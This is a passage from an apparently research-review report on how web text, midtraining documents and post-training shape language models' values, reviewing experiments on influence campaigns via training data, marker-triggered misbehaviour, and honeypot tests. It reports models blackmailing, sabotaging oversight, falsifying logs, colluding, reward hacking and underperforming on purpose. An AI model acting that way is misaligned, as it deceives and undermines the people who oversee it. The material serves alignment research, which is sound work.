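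They trained four finished models for three passes over each set, then on 5,000 instructions to restore the habit of answering questions. They measured personality with a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses what to do in a described situation. The table gives scores out of 100 for two traits.

| Model | Psychopathy: original | Control posts | Junk posts | Narcissism: original | Control posts | Junk posts |
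|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 |

The large rise in psychopathy scores appeared only in Llama 3 8B, where training on the control posts produced a rise about half as large. In Qwen3 4B, training on either set of posts lowered the score. The narcissism result was more consistent, with higher scores after training on junk posts than on control posts in three of the four models.

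The researchers tried a second definition of junk, using GPT-4o-mini to separate sensational or shallow posts from thoughtful ones. Llama's psychopathy score was then 46.1 after training on junk, 25.8 after training on good posts, and 9.3 after training on a mixture with 80% junk. A real effect of dose should have put the mixture's score between the other two, so much of the variation in this trait may come from something other than the quality of the posts.

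The evidence is stronger for effects on ability and safety. On a science test that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama scored 72.1% after training on control posts but 57.2% after training on popular short posts, mainly because it skipped the reasoning. Training on the popular posts also made it more willing to follow harmful instructions. Later training on ten times as many instruction examples did not fully fix either problem.

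The popular posts contained more anger, insults and negative feeling than the control posts, which might explain the changes in personality. But the two sets also differed in length and probably in subject, and Xing and colleagues don't treat tone as a proven cause. Most of the decline in ability disappeared when the learning rate was ten times lower. The experiment shows that text by ordinary users can change a finished model when it is the only new text the model gets. It gives little idea of what the same posts do in normal pretraining, where they are a small part of a large mixture and don't all come at the end.

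### Coordinated and independent writing

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of one kind of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language with little training text and few speakers elsewhere. Independent writers can match the volume, but they rarely share wording, and many of them disagree.

Shared wording may be the less important of these differences. Repetition helps a model memorise a slogan, but in the experiments with invented facts and false claims, models trained on varied text were better at applying what they had learned. The Llama 2 experiment can't isolate the effect of shared wording, because the scripted articles may have been more favourable than the unscripted ones as well as more uniform. Nobody has compared a thousand copies of an official argument with a thousand independent essays that reach the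 same conclusion.

The effect of many writers on a model's opinion probably depends on whether they give the same answer. In Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems, wrong answers that followed one rule kept their share of the model's probability, while scattered errors lost part of theirs. If a thousand people write that strangers can usually be trusted, each essay makes that answer more likely, even if one writer cites a returned wallet and another cites research on cooperation. A thousand people who oppose a proposed law for different reasons would make a model more likely to oppose it. They would have less effect on its answer to an open question about what is wrong with the law, because no single reason has much support.

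In the corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied, supporters of environmental protection outnumbered opponents without anyone organising them, and the models' outputs also favoured it. This may be the closest existing example of independent writers collectively shifting models' opinions, though the evidence is correlational.

A government can also remove opposing documents. If 50 documents support a policy and 50 oppose it, deleting 40 of the opposing ones raises support to 83%. Reaching 83% without deleting anything would take 200 new supporting documents. Independent writers can't remove what others have written, so they are most likely to have a similar effect on questions where they already agree and few others have written.

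### Languages with little text

The same reasoning suggests why models are easier to shift in a language with little training text. A ministry that publishes 10,000 articles about its own work would have little effect in English, but in Turkmen it could supply much of what a model learns on the subject. If few people abroad speak the language, few writers outside the government's reach can add a different view. Official information that isn't political can also have this effect. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs of similar influence from public health communication, and the exclusivity of the language again played an important part.

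Text in other languages limits the effect, because models carry some of what they learn from one language to another. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news in simplified Chinese also had effects in other scripts and languages. These were largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. Opinions from a language with a lot of text can therefore reach a related language with little text more easily than an unrelated one.

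Independent writers in a small language have the same advantage as the ministry. But an essay in Icelandic can only affect models trained on Icelandic, and it may hardly affect their answers in other languages.

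## What survives post-training

Web writing affects most users only if its influence on a model survives post-training, and results so far are mixed. Supervised finetuning removed most of a planted preference for one company over another, but Tice and colleagues' models kept most of the effect of documents about well-behaved AI. Later training can overwrite an earlier tendency, hide it or leave it unchanged, depending largely on what the later examples cover.

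### How later training acts on an earlier tendency

Supervised finetuning raises the probability of the answers in its examples. If the example answers about immigration are neutral, the model learns to be neutral on that subject, whatever it had learned from the web. Its answers on other subjects change only to the extent that they depend on the same parameters.

Preference tuning works on the difference between a better and a worse answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss for each pair is

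−log σ(β × [log(π(better) ÷ π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ π₀(worse))]).

Here π is a probability from the model in training, π₀ is the same probability before preference tuning began, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses. If both answers favour immigration and one is better written, the model mostly learns to write better.

Reinforcement learning usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that such training would ideally reach:

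π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) ÷ Z,

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is now larger when the penalty is weaker. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. If a model takes a distrustful view of a stranger 20% of the time and the reward depends only on whether its code runs, the figure stays at 20%.

The starting probability still matters when the reward favours one answer. Suppose distrustful answers earn more reward and β times the difference is 2, which multiplies their odds by about 7.4. A model that gave them 20% of the time would now give them 65% of the time, but one that started at 1% would reach only 7%.

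Real training is messier than the formulas, because training on one prompt also changes how the model responds to others. But the formulas show why a tendency can remain where post-training included no relevant examples. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, only 150,000 of the 2.15 million finetuning conversations were about safety, and most of those had little to do with the deception and power-seeking in the tests.

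### When expressed values change

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values of four base models through post-training, using Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). They finetuned each model on either WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, a dataset of generated instructions and answers. They measured each model's stances at regular intervals.

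Most of the change came early. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When it was trained on Alpaca, neutrality rose by only 1 point and support for immigration rose by 15. The datasets differed in the same way, though nobody had designed either to teach political values. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

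The researchers then applied three preference methods. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and uses it for reinforcement learning, DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. With the popular UltraFeedback dataset, the probability of neutral answers on abortion, immigration and climate change fell by 5 to 24 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of preference tuning minimal, which seems to understate a 24-point drop. They attribute the small shifts to the data, in which the paired answers usually took similar positions and differed in style.

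To test this explanation, they generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and rewarded one side. When DPO rewarded supportive answers, the smaller Llama model's support for immigration rose by 53 points. When it rewarded opposed answers, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO left support almost unchanged whichever side was rewarded, because it penalises departures from the finetuned model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. Preference tuning can therefore alter values, but it more easily strengthens a position the model already favours.

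*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* gives a more exact account of how much the balance of opinion in post-training data matters. The study used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. It varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, in three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The score for each finished model was

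agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group.

All five training sequences in the study began with supervised finetuning. Four added DPO, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or both in either order. On questions the training data covered, every sequence amplified the imbalance in the data, so a majority in the examples became a larger majority in the model's answers. This also held when the researchers measured the full distribution of answers instead of counting only each model's top choice. But when models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture they had trained on.

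Models shifted in the same direction on questions outside the training data, but by less. The shift tracked one group's share of the answers between 30% and 70%, then levelled off. Finetuning on opinions therefore affects answers to questions it didn't cover less predictably.

The study also tried to remove preferences. Eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B began with Democratic agreement scores between 0.00 and 0.99. A second round of supervised finetuning on roughly balanced data brought all of them to 0.5. DPO on balanced data left them close to their starting scores, and moving an extreme model back to the middle took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some models that went through GRPO couldn't return to the middle with any mixture. A likely reason is that GRPO learns from differences in reward among the model's own answers, and a model that always gives the same answer produces no such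 differences.

In both studies, a modest amount of finetuning could set a model's position on topics the examples covered. But neither study varied the pretraining text. If a lean from web writing behaves like the leans in these experiments, supervised finetuning on opinion examples would probably replace it, while later preference tuning on responses that differ in unrelated ways would leave much of it in place.

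A preference can also pass between models through text that never mentions it. In the same study, smaller models trained on 5,000 of a teacher model's answers to science, reasoning or mathematics questions took on some of the teacher's political, educational or religious leanings. Developers often finetune models on answers written by other models, so a tendency that an earlier model acquired from the web could reach a later one this way. However, the teachers in the experiment had learned their leanings from opinion examples.

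### When a model can state a rule but doesn't follow it

A model can still talk as if it has a tendency that no longer affects its choices. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a fictional world where AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, and another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew.

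The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of the charter documents. They then finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the finetuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. In the opposite experiment, a few charter examples reduced how often the model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

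In conversation, the two charter models recalled and endorsed the rules at about the same rate, although only one usually followed them. Tests that ask a model about its values could therefore miss a large change in its behaviour.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in another model, Gemma-4-26B. Charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model then learned from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards without reasoning. With reasoning, the model often considered the charter's rules and sometimes quoted them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or ignored them.

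They also tested whether models follow rules that the finetuning examples don't demonstrate. The charter had seven clauses, and the examples demonstrated only five. GLM followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% without them. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them. In another setting, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after finetuning than before it.

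These results suggest that a tendency can persist where post-training gives no examples, but the effect was weak even when the documents were written to teach that tendency. Most public writing that recommends a value resembles the descriptions more than the worked cases. The experiments mostly used one training run per condition and simple, invented tasks, so the figures may not carry over to broader traits such as honesty.

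### Differences that appear only with further training

Two models can also behave alike after supervised finetuning and then respond differently to the same next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of an early version of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on different text for another 500 million tokens, then finetuned them all identically. On tests of refusal, ability and following instructions, the copy trained on text about harmful requests scored within about a point of the one trained on ordinary web text.

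Preference tuning for helpfulness then made both models refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusal rates fell by an average of 32 points for the web-text model and 24 for the safety-text model. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task produced a wider gap, with drops of 17 and 6 points respectively, even though both models learned the arithmetic equally well. Testing the models only after supervised finetuning, before this further training, would not have revealed the difference.

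The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, so the effect was partly undesirable. The effect also depended heavily on the order and amount of training. Most of the protection disappeared when other web text followed the safety text. The difference fell to half a point in a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, where the same 500 million tokens equaled about 0.01% of its prior training.

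Lu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on text closer to public debate about AI, including model guidelines, discussions of alignment and surveys of people's values. This text had almost no consistent protective effect. The safety text that worked contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticisms of them. The results show that pretraining can leave a hidden difference, but give little reason to expect one from essays scattered through a large corpus.

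### What the base model contributes

Swapping post-training data between base models shows how much the base model and the data each contribute. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model. They finetuned each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which a 90% survival rate sounds better than a 10% death rate.

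Models finetuned from the same base, OLMo or T5, had more similar patterns of cognitive bias than models finetuned on the same data. The same was true of Llama 2 and Mistral models finetuned on two shared datasets. This is evidence that finetuning doesn't erase everything a base model learned, but cognitive biases differ from political opinions, and OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining text. The finding also doesn't contradict the results on expressed values, since instruction datasets are more likely to contain opinions about immigration than examples of how to avoid framing effects.

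The base model can also influence post-training through the reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Developers usually make a reward model by adapting a language model. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary.

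A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama group gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships. On 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The same difference appeared in the pretrained models and in reward models that the researchers trained themselves with identical data and settings.

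A leaning that a model acquires in pretraining could therefore affect the scores that are supposed to correct it. But Christian and colleagues didn't identify the text behind the difference, and Llama and Gemma differ in design and training as well as text. One-word answers are also very different from an assistant's advice.

Some evidence also comes from commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised finetuning after pretraining. The released and finetuned-only models behaved much alike on alignment dilemmas, harmful requests and coding tasks where they could cheat. The researchers attribute most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to pretraining and supervised finetuning together, but they didn't separate the effects of the two. They also warn that the result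 may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

The most realistic test of whether the effects of training on descriptions of AI survive reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI. Korbak, Raymond and their colleagues began with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model released in 2025. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' generated documents about AI systems choosing aligned actions (about 340 million tokens), and another on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose misaligned actions. A third version skipped this step.

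All three models then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents. The finished models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain differences in alignment. Each model reasoned before it answered or acted.

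| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that the documents covered | Aligned documents best, no documents next, misaligned documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a safety textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Both kinds of document matched or improved on no documents |
| Tasks with tools and several steps | No significant difference on average |

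The multiple-choice results agree with Tice and colleagues', though the differences between the three models were smaller and all three chose aligned answers much more often. So after reinforcement learning, the documents still affected the models' answers to questions close to the documents' subject matter.

The seven chat tests covered deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, blackmail, sabotage of oversight and other kinds of misconduct. On five of them, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. Aligned documents led to better results on blackmail, and misaligned ones did so on a test of concern for human wellbeing. Alignment improved during reinforcement learning on every test except blackmail.

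In the agentic tests, models could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of collusion with another AI and of falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking a long document. The three models' average results across the tests were indistinguishable. OpenAI concludes that the aligned documents did not meaningfully improve the model in realistic settings.

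One of the researchers who developed the method reads the results more favourably, arguing that the multiple-choice differences show that descriptions close to a test can still affect a model after heavy reinforcement learning. The chat results were also positive, especially early in that training, and both sets of documents helped on some agentic tests that resembled their scenarios. The researcher accepts that generalising from descriptions to agentic tasks is harder. The team spent only about three days making the documents, and the researcher expects better ones to have larger effects.

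Both sides suspect that the documents worked mainly by making the idea of alignment more prominent in the model. OpenAI compares this with the experiment where 4chan text made toxicity easier to correct. If they are right, a warning about dangerous AI and a story about a trustworthy one could have similar effects on an assistant's conversations. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' odd finding that misaligned documents led to a better-behaved model after post-training.

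The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because no version was trained on 340 million tokens about something else. Extra prose of any kind might have improved the chat scores. OpenAI also says the documents may have made models better at noticing tests, which would improve their scores without making them more trustworthy. As in most of this research, each condition had only one run.

Geodesic Research, the Cambridge organisation behind the original alignment pretraining work, now accepts that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once models go through commercial post-training. Its researchers suspect that long reinforcement learning on practical tasks is a major cause of misalignment. They plan to give models a good starting character and then test whether it survives that training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic have already reported that gains from training on documents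 about Claude's principles persisted through reinforcement learning.

### Returning to earlier tendencies

If post-training only covers up what a model learned before, a little more training might bring the earlier behaviour back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They divide it into resistance, a tendency to stay close to the pretrained model, and rebound, a tendency to return to it quickly.

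To test whether models resist finetuning, the researchers saved three versions of a model as it was finetuned. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in every comparison, across three datasets and three Llama models. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

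In the rebound test, the researchers first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then finetuned them on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training scored higher before the negative training, but their scores fell faster during it and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first, then levelled off. It was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama versions trained on more pretraining text.

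Ji and colleagues explain the pattern by the relative sizes of the datasets, which they compare to springs of different stiffness:

force ∝ size of dataset i × change in the model's distance from dataset i.

If the force is the same for both datasets, the model moves less far from the larger one. Olmo 3 7B had about 130 times as many pretraining tokens as supervised finetuning tokens, so on this account a small disturbance would move the model about 130 times as far from its finetuning data as from its pretraining data. But the derivation treats all the data as one mixture and ignores the order of training, which Lu and colleagues found matters a great deal in practice.

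The rebound experiment also doesn't establish that the models were returning to what they learned in pretraining. Finetuning on unsafe answers teaches unsafe answers directly, so a model could become less safe without recovering anything from pretraining. The faster decline in safety after more positive training is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence for elasticity. Ji and colleagues say they haven't tested the effect systematically across all stages of pretraining and alignment.

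*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found a similar effect in political opinions. Some models leaned Republican after their first stage of finetuning, then Democratic after two later stages. Finetuning these models on Republican answers flipped 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for models that had leaned Democratic all along. A model can therefore be easier to turn back to a preference it once held, at least when that preference also came from post-training.

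However, models revert only when further training pushes them in the relevant direction. Further training on subjects unrelated to alignment left the misalignment rates of Tice and colleagues' models roughly unchanged. A web author's influence is therefore unlikely to reappear just because a developer trains the finished model a little more.

### Is pretraining a minor influence?

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives one argument that web writing hardly affects a model's alignment. The group had published a detailed scenario in which AI systems develop goals their makers didn't want, and some readers worried that such stories could make future models behave that way. The group replies that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more.

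The group's main example is Claude, which behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like a science-fiction robot. The group observes that Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most web writers care about less. It expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to shape values even more as developers use more computing power for it. Such training could reward a drive to succeed at tasks, regardless of what the model had learned about AI from pretraining.

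The group also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A Claude model did more of it after training on invented documents that said Claude often reward hacks. Every later form of training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the problem, though a small increase remained in one condition. The model was trained on the documents after pretraining, and the group expects them to have more effect at that stage than the same text would have in a huge pretraining corpus.

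Finally, any one scenario is "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the stories about good and bad machines and people. The group argues that if the effect turned out to be serious, developers could filter the training data or add stories about well-behaved AI, which would be more practical than asking everyone to stop writing about the risk.

The argument is strong where developers train a behaviour directly. In the studies of political values and of the shipping dispatchers, a small number of examples overrode a large amount of earlier training. The evidence on persistence also doesn't show that a single essay has a noticeable effect.

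It is weaker as a claim about everything a model does. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objects in a comment that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is far from its post-training examples. The reader suggests that chatbots that encourage users' delusions resemble manipulative literary characters such as Iago. This example is speculative, since rewards for pleasing users could produce the same behaviour. But the general point agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of Claude's blackmail. The dispatchers also partly obeyed rules that had not been demonstrated, which shows that earlier text can have some effect in such situations.

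A training stage's share of computing power is also a poor measure of its influence over values, as the group partly concedes by calling the link intuitive. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of computing power on mathematics without rewarding one moral view over another. The similarity between Gemini models with and without reinforcement learning is evidence that the later stage doesn't always dominate. It doesn't settle the question for models with much longer training on agentic tasks, the case that most concerns the AI Futures Project.

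Ji and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because good behaviour after post-training doesn't prove that the earlier tendency has gone. But they don't show that a finished model will drift back towards the average web page by itself. This leaves a narrower argument, that post-training usually outweighs pretraining on the behaviour it covers, while pretraining can still matter for behaviour it misses and for how a model responds to later training. OpenAI's agentic results suggest that even there, descriptions of how AI systems behave may have little effect on what a model does when it has tools and a task to finish.

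## Curated training data compared with diffuse writing

Developers choose the text for the later stages of training, and they can write it for a specific purpose. Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude misbehaving in scenarios like the blackmail test gives the clearest measure of what such text can do. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on many datasets and compared how the models behaved on the same tests.

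### Good conduct and the reasons for it

The tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three of them (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). To reduce this, the researchers generated about 10,000 conversations (30 million tokens) based on similar scenarios and kept only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training the model on these conversations lowered the rate only to 15%.

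They then had the model write its answers with extra instructions to think about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to answer that way without them. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it devoted more of each answer to its ethical reasons. In one example, it refuses to alter performance data because that would falsify records, and decides to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

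The most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no honeypots. In one, a user who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Three million tokens of such advice reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, which matters because a model can learn to pass one kind of test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypot examples, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

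Most of the gain came from one editing step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step the rate was 19%, so unrevised answers to the same kinds of question had very little effect.

### Documents about Claude's constitution

The advice dataset doesn't resemble web text, but Anthropic also generated documents that do. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided each into subtypes, wrote several documents for each subtype and revised them. These included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution or showed an AI acting on it. Claude was instructed to vary the tone and include some criticism of the constitution.

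The researchers trained base models on these documents and then on ordinary conversations. Training on more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19% in the best result. It was still falling at 350 million tokens.

In one experiment, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories narrated the AI's thoughts during ordinary difficult conversations, as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism of itself. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

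In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Desiree Cho and colleagues examined whether the content or the form of midtraining data based on Anthropic's constitution has more effect on a model's behavior. According to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*, the presence of the constitution's content mattered more than its structure. Models trained on this data did better than a control model on several safety tests, including some with unfamiliar questions, and were less likely to blackmail. Some of these advantages persisted through supervised finetuning and further training on unrelated tasks, but others faded, especially when a model faced pressure or conflicting values.

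The form of the training data made some difference at Anthropic. Documents that imitated web writing, or discussed the constitution as a student might discuss a country's constitution, worked better than other types. When the researchers converted documents into questions and answers, models learned facts about the constitution less well, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that earlier training prepares models to learn facts from documents, while training on answers may only teach the assistant to make up claims about the subject.

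### Whether the gains last

To test whether these gains survive reinforcement learning, Anthropic prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

- one with ordinary finetuning only
- one with constitution documents, then the same finetuning
- one with constitution documents, then high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
- one with constitution documents, then answers to questions about Claude's values

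All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving well. This is good evidence that the effect persists when later rewards favour the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if the tasks themselves encourage it. OpenAI's results were mixed when it used reinforcement learning without safety training.

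Outside groups have found faster decay. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals because ordinary post-training largely leaves it out. They trained one copy of an already trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 generated documents that presented animal welfare as a normal part of competent decisions. They trained another copy on about as many questions with compassionate answers. A separate language model then graded the copies' answers to 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and similar subjects.

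| Later training on unrelated instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row doesn't show that documents are a better format than conversations. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the conversations, where only the assistant's words counted in training. The scores also partly measure how well a model answers questions, which is probably why the second model improved during unrelated training. In a separate comparison, a model trained on animal-welfare documents scored 55.7%, and one trained on documents about dense cities scored 44.8%. That 11-point difference is a better estimate of the subject matter's effect.

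Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded because they added the documents after post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before it. This does not fully explain the fading. In a follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a base model, and compassion still faded after some kinds of finetuning. The model scored 60.2% on English questions after training on the compassion documents. Its score fell to 35.7% after finetuning on 5,000 examples of general assistance, but rose to 65.2% after finetuning on 5,000 coding examples instead.

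Reinforcement learning lowered the compassion score more. On the full set of 114 questions in several languages, the starting model's average works out at about 44%. It fell to 15.4% after training for general helpfulness and to 30.3% after training on code. The general-assistance examples also lowered the model's score on a wider test of moral reasoning, from 58.0% to 46.4%, so some of the apparent loss of compassion may be a decline in how fully the model answered.

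In a larger experiment, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether midtraining can limit the harm from later bad examples. The researchers generated documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a special marker appears in their instructions. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then on ordinary conversations, and finally on dangerous advice with the marker present. Without the marker, the model's misalignment rate on requests for advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. But the results did not hold up reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during the last stage that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked better than training on the documents.

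### Tokens and effects

The table lists these results alongside earlier ones from the experiments closest to ordinary public text. Percentages are rates of misbehaviour unless the row is labelled otherwise.

| Study and text | Tokens | Stage | Effect | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues: natural text about AI, removed | 50 billion | Throughout | 45% → 31% | 41% without the filter, 31% with it |
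| Tice and colleagues: aligned-AI documents | 5.5 billion | Throughout | 45% → 9% | 41% without them, 12% with them |
| Tice and colleagues: aligned-AI documents | About 500 million | Midtraining | 45% → 6% | 41% without them, 20% with them |
| Graf and colleagues: texts favouring a company | 520,000 | Throughout pretraining | Preference up 11 points | Up 2 points |
| Waight and colleagues: scripted Chinese news | Up to 3.3 million | Extra pretraining | – | More favourable answer almost 80% of the time |
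| Kutasov and colleagues: constitution documents, some fiction | Over 300 million | Before finetuning | Over 60% → 25% | Similar documents kept their benefit through reinforcement learning |
| Kutasov and colleagues: good conduct | 30 million | Finetuning | 22% → 15% | – |
| Kutasov and colleagues: ethical advice | 3 million | Finetuning | 22% → about 1% | – |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh: animal-welfare documents | 5.12 million | After post-training | Compassion score 77%, against 40% with example answers | 52% for both |
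| O'Brien and colleagues: misbehaviour tied to a marker | 300 million | Midtraining | – | 49% without them, 21% with them |
| OpenAI: aligned-AI documents | 340 million | Midtraining | – | Better multiple-choice answers, no average gain on tasks with tools |

Ranking the effects by size per token would be misleading. A ten-point drop in blackmail isn't equivalent to a ten-point drop in bad multiple-choice answers, and a rate already near zero can't fall much further, however much text a developer adds. Effects also level off as the amount of text grows. For example, ten times as much text about companies barely changed the largest model's preference. Some token counts include whole documents while others include only the assistant's answers, and the models differ in size and earlier training.

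Comparing results within one study is safer. In Tice and colleagues' base models, removing natural text about AI lowered the misalignment rate by 0.28 points per billion tokens. Adding generated documents about aligned AI lowered it by 6.5 points per billion when they were added throughout training, and by 77 when they were added only in midtraining. Per token, adding the generated documents was therefore about 23 and 280 times as effective as removing natural text. After post-training, the factors were about 27 and 220. Measuring the effect as a change in log-odds, which corrects for there being less room to improve near zero, gives similar factors of about 30 and 400.

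These factors partly reflect how closely the generated documents matched the test and how many irrelevant pages the filter removed.

Two other comparisons show how much good selection matters within a developer's own data. Anthropic's advice data achieved the same result as its honeypot examples with 1/28 as many tokens. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting finetuning examples overrode most of the effect of 190 million tokens of midtraining documents, more than 2,000 times as many.

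A reasonable estimate is that well-chosen text shifts a model's dispositions between ten and a thousand times as much per token as bulk writing on the same subject, and possibly more when it consists of finetuning examples. The evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

### Where the advantage comes from

Curated data is efficient partly because it is added late in training, although in Tice and colleagues' experiment the advantage of adding it late appeared only in the base models and reversed after post-training.

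Minder and colleagues gave two models the same 2.7 billion tokens of comments about values, spread throughout pretraining for the first model and only at the end for the second. After identical finetuning, the first model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 points less often than the second. The gap was only about 4 points between smaller models with less pretraining. Both models got worse after further training on chemistry, but the first still did better. However, the late comments worked at least as well for helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

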